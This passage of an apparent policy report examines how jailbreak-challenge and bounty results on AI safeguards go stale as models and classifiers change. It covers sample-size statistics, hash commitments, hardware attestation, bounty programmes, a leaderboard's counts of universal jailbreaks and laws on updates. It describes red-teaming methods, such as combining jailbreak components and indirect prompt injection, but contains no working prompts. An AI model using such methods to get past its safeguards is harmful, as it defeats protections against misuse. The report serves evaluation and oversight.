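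Sending identical prompts to both versions can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, where every prompt that got past the old version also gets past the new one, about 390 are enough. But the tester needs access to both versions, or records of how the old one handled each prompt. A tester who runs the comparison every week for a year at the 5% significance level should also expect two or three false alarms, even if nothing changes.

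A tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests from an ordinary account may also be banned before finishing. With the developer's permission, the tester can finish, but a developer that can recognise the account could apply stricter safeguards to it than to ordinary accounts.

A similar calculation applies to the many challenges that end without a single break. If each attempt independently has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of no success in 300 attempts is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so zero breaks in 300 attempts rule out a break rate much above 1% with 95% confidence. This 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a break.

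The independence assumption rarely holds when people are trying to break a system. Suppose the 300 attempts were 30 techniques, each tried in ten slightly different wordings that succeed or fail together. The testers then have only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

Attackers also learn from failure, so the probability of success changes from one attempt to the next. Applying the formula to the first five days of Anthropic's February 2025 demo would have given a tiny upper limit on that probability, yet four people finished the demo in the next two days. The formula is valid for a fixed list of prompts drawn at random from a larger set, and its result applies only to that set. For attackers who adapt, the hours they spent are more informative than the number of messages they sent.

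### Committing to a configuration in advance

A developer can prove that it didn't redefine the tested configuration after seeing the result, and it can do so without revealing any details to attackers. The proof relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different code, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The procedure would go like this:

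1. Before the challenge, the developer writes a manifest, a file that lists the whole configuration. It contains the hashes of the model's and classifiers' weights, the thresholds, the system prompt, and the routing and account rules.
2. The developer adds a long random number to the manifest.
3. It hashes the manifest and publishes the code with the date.
4. Participants attack the system.
5. An auditor receives the manifest in confidence, hashes it and checks that the code matches the published one.
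6. The auditor inspects the production system, hashes its parts and compares them with the manifest.

The random number keeps the secret settings from being guessed. Without it, someone who knew everything in the manifest except one threshold could hash a version for each plausible value, perhaps a thousand in all, and see which hash matched the published code.

The match in step 5 shows only that the developer wrote this manifest before the challenge. The developer could still have run the challenge on a different system, so the auditor needs to inspect the challenge servers as well as production. The inspection also covers only one moment, and a developer could restore the old thresholds the night before the auditor's visit, which is a reason for unannounced checks or for logs that the developer can't edit.

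A single hash of the entire manifest would change even if someone only corrected a comma in the system prompt. The separate hashes inside the manifest are more useful because the auditor can use them to report, for example, that the model and classifiers are the same but a threshold has changed.

Commitments can also make it harder for a developer to publish only the best of several results. If participants refuse to start until the developer has published a code for the configuration they will attack, outsiders can count the codes and ask for the result of each test. The developer could still run secret tests with its own staff.

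### Hardware attestation

With a commitment alone, the public depends on an auditor who has seen the production system. Hardware attestation could replace much of that inspection with a proof from the computer that handles the request. Some processors can run a program in an isolated region, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use one to prove that an agent's answer passed through a particular guardrail:

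1. The hardware hashes the guardrail program as it loads it. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The developer's agent runs inside the same region, under the guardrail's control, and its instructions stay private.
3. When the agent answers, the program hashes the user's request together with the answer.
4. The hardware platform signs a statement containing both hashes, with a key that users can trace back to the manufacturer or cloud provider.
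5. The user checks the signature, checks that the second hash fits the conversation, and compares the measurement with the one expected for the public guardrail code.

Jin and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer who altered the guardrail, the signed statement or the answer. The checks caught all 210 attempts. Running the guardrails and the agent in the isolated region made them 25% to 38% slower, and the machine's hourly cost rose from about one cent to 19 cents.

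Cai and colleagues measured a smaller penalty for running a language model itself. On a recent Nvidia chip with 64 simultaneous requests, a small Llama model produced about 3% less text per second, although users waited 16% longer for the first word. These figures may not apply to the leading commercial models, which are much larger and run on many chips at once. Cai and colleagues think the main obstacle is that providers have to install the right hardware and agree to offer the proof.

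An attestation proves only what its measurement covers. If a product loads its blocking threshold from a settings file after launch, the developer can change the threshold without changing the measurement. *KNOX* (2026) addresses a similar problem for AI agents by signing the agent's policy together with the inputs it came from, so that nobody can later swap in a more permissive policy. A developer could sign thresholds and account rules in the same way.

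The proof can also leave out parts of the safeguard that run on another machine. In one of their two tests, Jin and colleagues used a guardrail model, Llama Guard 3, through an outside company's API. The attestation proved that the program had sent the text to that company, but not which model had judged it, so the user has to trust the company's label. Providers can also sign their answers without attested hardware, but this proves even less. *AEX* (2026), which proposes such a scheme, states that its signatures don't establish the exact weights or rule out hidden prompts and policy systems.

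Users also need to know which measurement to expect. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", and that a measurement is reassuring only if it can be traced to source code that someone has audited. No company is likely to publish its misuse classifiers for this purpose. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) suggests comparing the measurement with a manifest of approved versions. An auditor could approve each version of a secret classifier, and users would then need to trust the auditor and the hardware maker. If a company patched its safeguards every day, someone would have to approve a new version every day.

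The technology is therefore fairly mature for proving that a known program ran, but much less mature for proving that a company used a particular full set of safeguards. As far as is publicly known, none of the challenge results described so far came with an attestation for the deployed classifiers.

### Whether a difference matters

Even a perfect check of this kind shows only whether two systems are the same. In Jin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, so a user with flawless proof that it had run would still be relying on a guardrail that missed almost half of it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the paper's method as proof of safety.

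Conversely, a detected difference may be harmless. Mei and colleagues' method flagged one service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. That service openly adds its own system prompt to requests, so the flags were not evidence that it had substituted another model. Gao and colleagues' distance measure accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much services differed at solving programming problems. How resistance to jailbreaks varies with that distance is unknown.

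Checking the parts separately can also mislead. The Mistral 7B update halved the detection rate of Shire and Kim's frozen probe, but only the model's hash would have changed. The hashes of the probe and its threshold would have stayed the same, so an auditor who checked only the safeguards would have reported that they were intact.

If the auditor finds that a classifier has changed since the challenge, they can't tell from the hash whether the new version is more or less resistant to jailbreaks. Someone has to attack the new version to find out.

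## Testing that follows the updates: standing bounties, repeat tests and legal duties

A developer can have people attack each new version by leaving a challenge open, by repeating it on a schedule, or by repeating it whenever the safeguards change. Several programmes of this kind started or expanded in 2026. How much any of them reveals about the current product depends on four questions:

- Which configuration is in scope?
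- Does the scope follow updates, both to the model and to the safeguards around it?
- Does anyone record the version and date of each result?
- Does anyone publish the failures?

### Standing bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI turned its biology bounty for GPT-5.5 into a standing private programme, the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were in scope until 27 July, and only GPT-5.6 after that. In the announcement, OpenAI names the model but not the product or the safeguard settings, whereas the original GPT-5.5 bounty was limited to Codex Desktop.

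The scope is meant to move on to later models, but OpenAI promises to announce those changes only to participants, who have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. On 29 October, the public invitation still named no model later than GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Perhaps GPT-6 Astra had no biology bounty yet, or had one that outsiders didn't know about.

OpenAI has also changed the test between editions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required one prompt that would get answers to ten questions, and the GPT-5.5 edition required only five. A jailbreak that worked on each question with an independent probability of 80% would succeed on all ten about 11% of the time and on all five about 33% of the time. A win in the second bounty but not the first would therefore not by itself show that GPT-5.5's safeguards were weaker than GPT-5's.

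Anthropic's standing biology bounty deals with updates better. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants get free access to an alias, a model name that always leads to the company's most advanced model and the classifiers currently live on it. The bounty therefore covers a retrained classifier as soon as customers get it. The alias covers only that one model, so customers who stay on an older one can't rely on the programme in the same way. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and it sometimes runs separate tests of classifiers it hopes to launch.

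The programme does much worse on publication. Participants may say that it exists and that they take part, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or any information about the classifiers and models they attacked. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit, so it could announce a good result at any time, while a participant who knew of a bad one would need permission to disclose it. Each year, Anthropic could publish how many universal jailbreaks participants found, and in which configurations, without giving attackers much help.

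For cybersecurity, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme when Fable 5 returned from its suspension. Security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. A Spanish security blog, in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), contrasts this with the ChatGPT bug bounty, which doesn't accept jailbreaks. (OpenAI handles biology jailbreaks in the separate programme.)

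The programme covers Fable 5 with whatever classifiers it has that day, and Anthropic warns that these might change in response to feedback, some of which will come from the programme itself. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock, and it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. This should shorten the time a reported jailbreak keeps working, but participants' reports will also keep changing the system they are attacking.

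A lack of reports to a bounty programme doesn't prove that nobody has found a jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. They wrote this in August, after all three programmes had opened. Gleave heads FAR.AI, whose work includes finding jailbreaks, so he has an interest in better reporting channels and experience with the existing ones.

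### Gray Swan's arena

Gray Swan, which ran the Fable 5 bounty with Anthropic, also hosts contests covering models from several developers. It relaunched its public Arena on 20 October 2026 with a contest offering $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

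The contest is about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material for an AI agent to read and follow. The agent's user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A model could resist hidden instructions very well and still help a user build a weapon, so the results will be only weak evidence about misuse safeguards.

The Arena is more useful here as an example of how a repeated contest can change. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first contest, in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the better-defended models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and jailbreaking them takes more technical skill. Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. If a model takes longer to jailbreak in 2026 than its predecessor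 did in 2024, that may be partly because fewer skilled people are attacking it.

He also said that every model on the public Arena has guardrails, but that private arenas for AI companies, where participants sign non-disclosure agreements, sometimes use models without them. A result from "the Gray Swan arena" could therefore describe a system with or without guardrails.

Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks. The tracker's strong point is that the company publishes the results and lets anyone reuse them with attribution. The company pays for the evaluations itself and keeps control of the findings. It also does paid work for the developers it ranks, and says it has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

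The version names are less clear. In a benchmark of whether models cheat to score well on a task, Gray Swan lists "GPT6-Astra" among the models with the lowest rates. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives the lowest rate to "GPT-6.2 Astra". A reader of both can't tell whether these are one system or two. iAfrica also reports the finding most relevant to jailbreaks, that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. If so, a score from a single attempt per request overstates how well those safeguards hold up against someone persistent.

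### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard uses a fixed set of attacks instead of a contest, which makes repeat tests much easier to compare. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) randomly combined 67 known jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The attacks had to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

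Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages:

1. Each attack was tried on eight requests per domain and went forward if it succeeded on at least half.
2. The survivors faced 24 other requests in the same domain, with the same pass mark.
3. The remaining attacks ran on all 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

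| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating actual prices. The last two are statistical lower bounds. With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the share of working combinations could be as high as about one in 330, at 95% confidence. For Grok 4.5, the share was one in 16.

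The automatic graders probably missed some jailbreaks. When Timm and colleagues checked them against human labels on 600 responses, the graders had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those rates held for every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests, by human judgement, to reach a measured 75%. The researchers acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that this doesn't change the ranking. Their argument is convincing for the gap between 385 and zero, but less so for the exact zeros.

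A larger limitation is that none of the attacks adapted to the model's responses. This and OpenAI's last fixes may explain why FAR.AI found nothing on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the AI Security Institute's experts had broken the model's cyber safeguards in every round before the launch. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

Because the attacks were the same each time, the leaderboard can show what changed between versions. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and its successor, Grok 4.5, in the week of 13 July. Ten of the expert attacks were universal biology jailbreaks for the older model, but none were for the newer one. In the other four domains, the number of universal jailbreaks stayed about the same or rose. The update therefore improved Grok's safeguards for biology but not for most of the other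 domains.

FAR.AI promises to update the leaderboard with each major model release, but that rule would not cover the most relevant change to Fable 5. FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July and published the results on 29 July. Nine days later, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one that allows much more. Fable 5's clean biology result therefore applies to the old classifier, but the rule doesn't require a new test because the model's name didn't change.

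| Programme | Configuration in scope | Does the scope follow updates? | Version and date | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | GPT-5.6 since 27 July 2026, product not named | To new models, when OpenAI tells participants | Public for the model only | No promise to publish |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | The live model and classifiers on its most advanced model | Yes, for both | Participants may not disclose them | Public only if Anthropic agrees |
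| Anthropic's cyber programme | Fable 5 with its current classifiers | To new classifiers | No promise to publish | No promise to publish |
| Gray Swan's October contest | Models with guardrails | New scenarios each week | Not given at the launch | Not given at the launch |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Named models, through the API | To major new models | Model and test week, but not the classifiers | Public, without details that would help attackers |

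### What a moving target costs

NIST, the US standards institute, argues that security evaluations have to keep evolving because real attackers keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to particular defences. Testing whatever system is live, as Anthropic's alias allows, is the obvious response, but it loses much of what made a frozen target useful.

Hours of testing should not be added together when the system changes partway through. Suppose participants in a bounty spend 600 hours without finding a jailbreak, but the developer replaces the classifier 20 hours before the end. If an expert needs 50 hours on average to break the new classifier, and finds jailbreaks at a constant rate, the classifier has a 67% chance of surviving those 20 hours. The developer could then truthfully report 600 hours without a jailbreak even though the current classifier is quite weak. The report should instead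 give 580 hours for the old configuration and 20 for the new one.

Findings also become harder to reproduce. Suppose a participant reports an attack that works on 40% of attempts, and the developer tries it three times the next day without success. An update may have blocked it, but three failures in a row would happen about 22% of the time even if nothing had changed. The participant may lose the prize for a real jailbreak, and the developer may wrongly mark the problem as fixed.

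Changes to the test cause similar problems. When CalypsoAI, a security company with its own model leaderboard, had AI agents write a new set of 10,000 attack prompts, average scores dropped by 12.5% across all the models tested. The models probably didn't all get worse at once, so the drop mostly reflects stronger attacks. Testers can check for such changes by including an open-weight model, run on their own computer, in every edition. Nobody can update that copy, so if its score changes by more than chance would explain, the test has changed.

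Severity ratings can drift in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a draft scale that rates a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures. Like Anthropic's draft, it uses a baseline that moves as other tools improve. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* points out that a zero in 2026 may therefore not mean the same as a zero in 2028. To compare years, readers would need each jailbreak's success rate as well as its rating.

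### A frozen copy, a live target and named triggers

A developer can get most of the benefits of both kinds of test by keeping a copy of the configuration from the original challenge and running it alongside the live system. Testers can use the copy for comparisons and reruns, and use the live system to find out what attackers could do today.

Suppose testers run their best current attacks on both systems in March and again in June (the numbers are invented).

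| Share of attacks that succeed | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 2% | 8% |
| Live system | 2% | 5% |

The frozen copy hasn't changed, so its increase of six points must come from better attacks. Against those same attacks, the live system does three points better than the copy, so the updates helped, though not enough to keep up with the attackers. Someone who saw only the live system's results, in the second row, could not tell either of these things and would conclude that three months of updates had weakened the product.

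The copy also settles most disputes over whether an attack can be reproduced, provided the developer saves a new one whenever the target changes. If an attack still works on the saved copy but repeatedly fails on the live system, an update probably stopped it. The main drawback is security, because old copies still have vulnerabilities that the developer has since fixed in the live system. The developer would have to give only vetted testers access and eventually delete the oldest copies.

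The third part of the design is a list of changes that trigger a new test. The AI Security Institute's two triggers, significant system changes and outside developments, leave the developer to decide what counts as significant, perhaps when a launch is already late. A list like the following, published before the first test, would leave less room for argument:

| Change | Minimum new test |
|---|---|
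| The developer retrains the model | Check every probe's false positives and detection at its threshold, then attack the whole system |
| It retrains or replaces a classifier | Rerun stored attacks, and have people look for new ones in the topics it covers |
| It raises a blocking threshold | Rerun stored attacks that scored between the old and new thresholds, then try new disguises |
| It patches a reported jailbreak | Try variations on that jailbreak, and time a new search |
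| It adds a product or changes the fallback model | Send harmful requests through the actual product |
| Someone publishes a new attack method | Try it on the frozen copy and the live system |
| None of these happens for 90 days | Run a short search on the live system |

Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 would have triggered the second test and possibly the third. Stored attacks are especially useful for the third test because the developer can immediately count how many previously blocked attacks would now get through. That number is a minimum, since attackers can also design new disguises for the higher threshold.

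Human testing after every patch would be impractical. Sangfor's automated system handled 14 threats in about three months, roughly one a week. Automated reruns could cover patches like those, with human testing after a set number of patches and after any change that lets more requests through. It matters more that developers share a list of what triggers human testing than exactly what is on it. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is still no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments.

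Even a good test goes out of date while the testers write it up. Suppose a developer updates its safeguards every 10 days and testers publish 60 days after they finish. The developer has made six updates by then, so if the testers attacked version 1, customers are using version 7. If each update has an independent 5% chance of seriously weakening the safeguards, the chance that at least one of the six did so is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Publishing after 15 days would leave the result one version old and cut that chance to 5%. When a careful report needs two months, the testers could rerun their main attacks on the live system in the final week and include both test dates.

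### What the law requires after a change

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the clearest rule on updates. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the serious risks from its model are acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. Examples include further training, new tools, a major change in how people use the model, and developments that cast doubt on earlier evaluations. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months,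 with some exceptions.

This duty can apply when a company changes a classifier without releasing a new model. If the company's explanation depends on a biology classifier and the company loosens it, the explanation may no longer hold. But the company first judges whether the change is material, and the full report goes to the AI Office, not the public. The six-month limit also leaves time for many updates between two reports, about 18 if the company makes one every 10 days.

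California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning, and doesn't specify how much modification is substantial. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide this. On the most natural reading, a separate classifier isn't part of the model, so replacing it would not require a new report unless the developer's own framework called for one.

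SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, and this rule may matter more for old challenge results. It has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might have trouble relying on that exception if it kept advertising an April result in August, knowing that it had since removed the classifier responsible for it. The company would then have a legal reason to correct the claim, but not to run a new test.

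New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach, so it leaves much the same gap for classifiers. Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits, and whether they close the gap depends on what auditors check. If a company's written policy allows untested classifier changes, an auditor who checks only whether the company followed that policy will not object to one. Comparing the record of changes with the record of tests would reveal the untested change.

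### Voluntary promises in 2026

Anthropic made the promise that most directly covers classifier changes when it restored Fable 5. It said that when it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will tell the US government and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. The promise applies even without a new model. The patch for Amazon's technique was an early example.

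The wording covers changes that tighten safeguards but not changes that loosen them. Anthropic's August change to Fable 5's biology classifier, for instance, wasn't a response to a jailbreak. Anthropic also promises government partners early access to models and their safeguards before release, but only for models that materially advance AI capabilities relevant to national security. A weaker classifier on an existing model therefore falls outside both promises, even though it is the kind of change most likely to make an old challenge result too optimistic. Anthropic may have shared the August classifier anyway. Adding "or when we relax a safeguard" to the first promise would make clear that it covers such changes.

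Embedded evaluators could cover both directions. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, as the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator inside the company could learn of a threshold change on the day it happened and ask for a test before the change reached customers. That depends on whether evaluators may see the safeguards' change records and publish their findings without the company's approval.

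Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor for each. The Associated Press described it as a plan for the companies to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor would still improve on the situation Brundage (2026) described in January, when outsiders had no reliable way to judge whether the leading developers' safety claims were accurate. Auditing challenge results would be fairly simple. Each time a company cited one, the auditor would need to find out which configuration the participants attacked, list every change since then, and check whether anyone had attacked the updated system.
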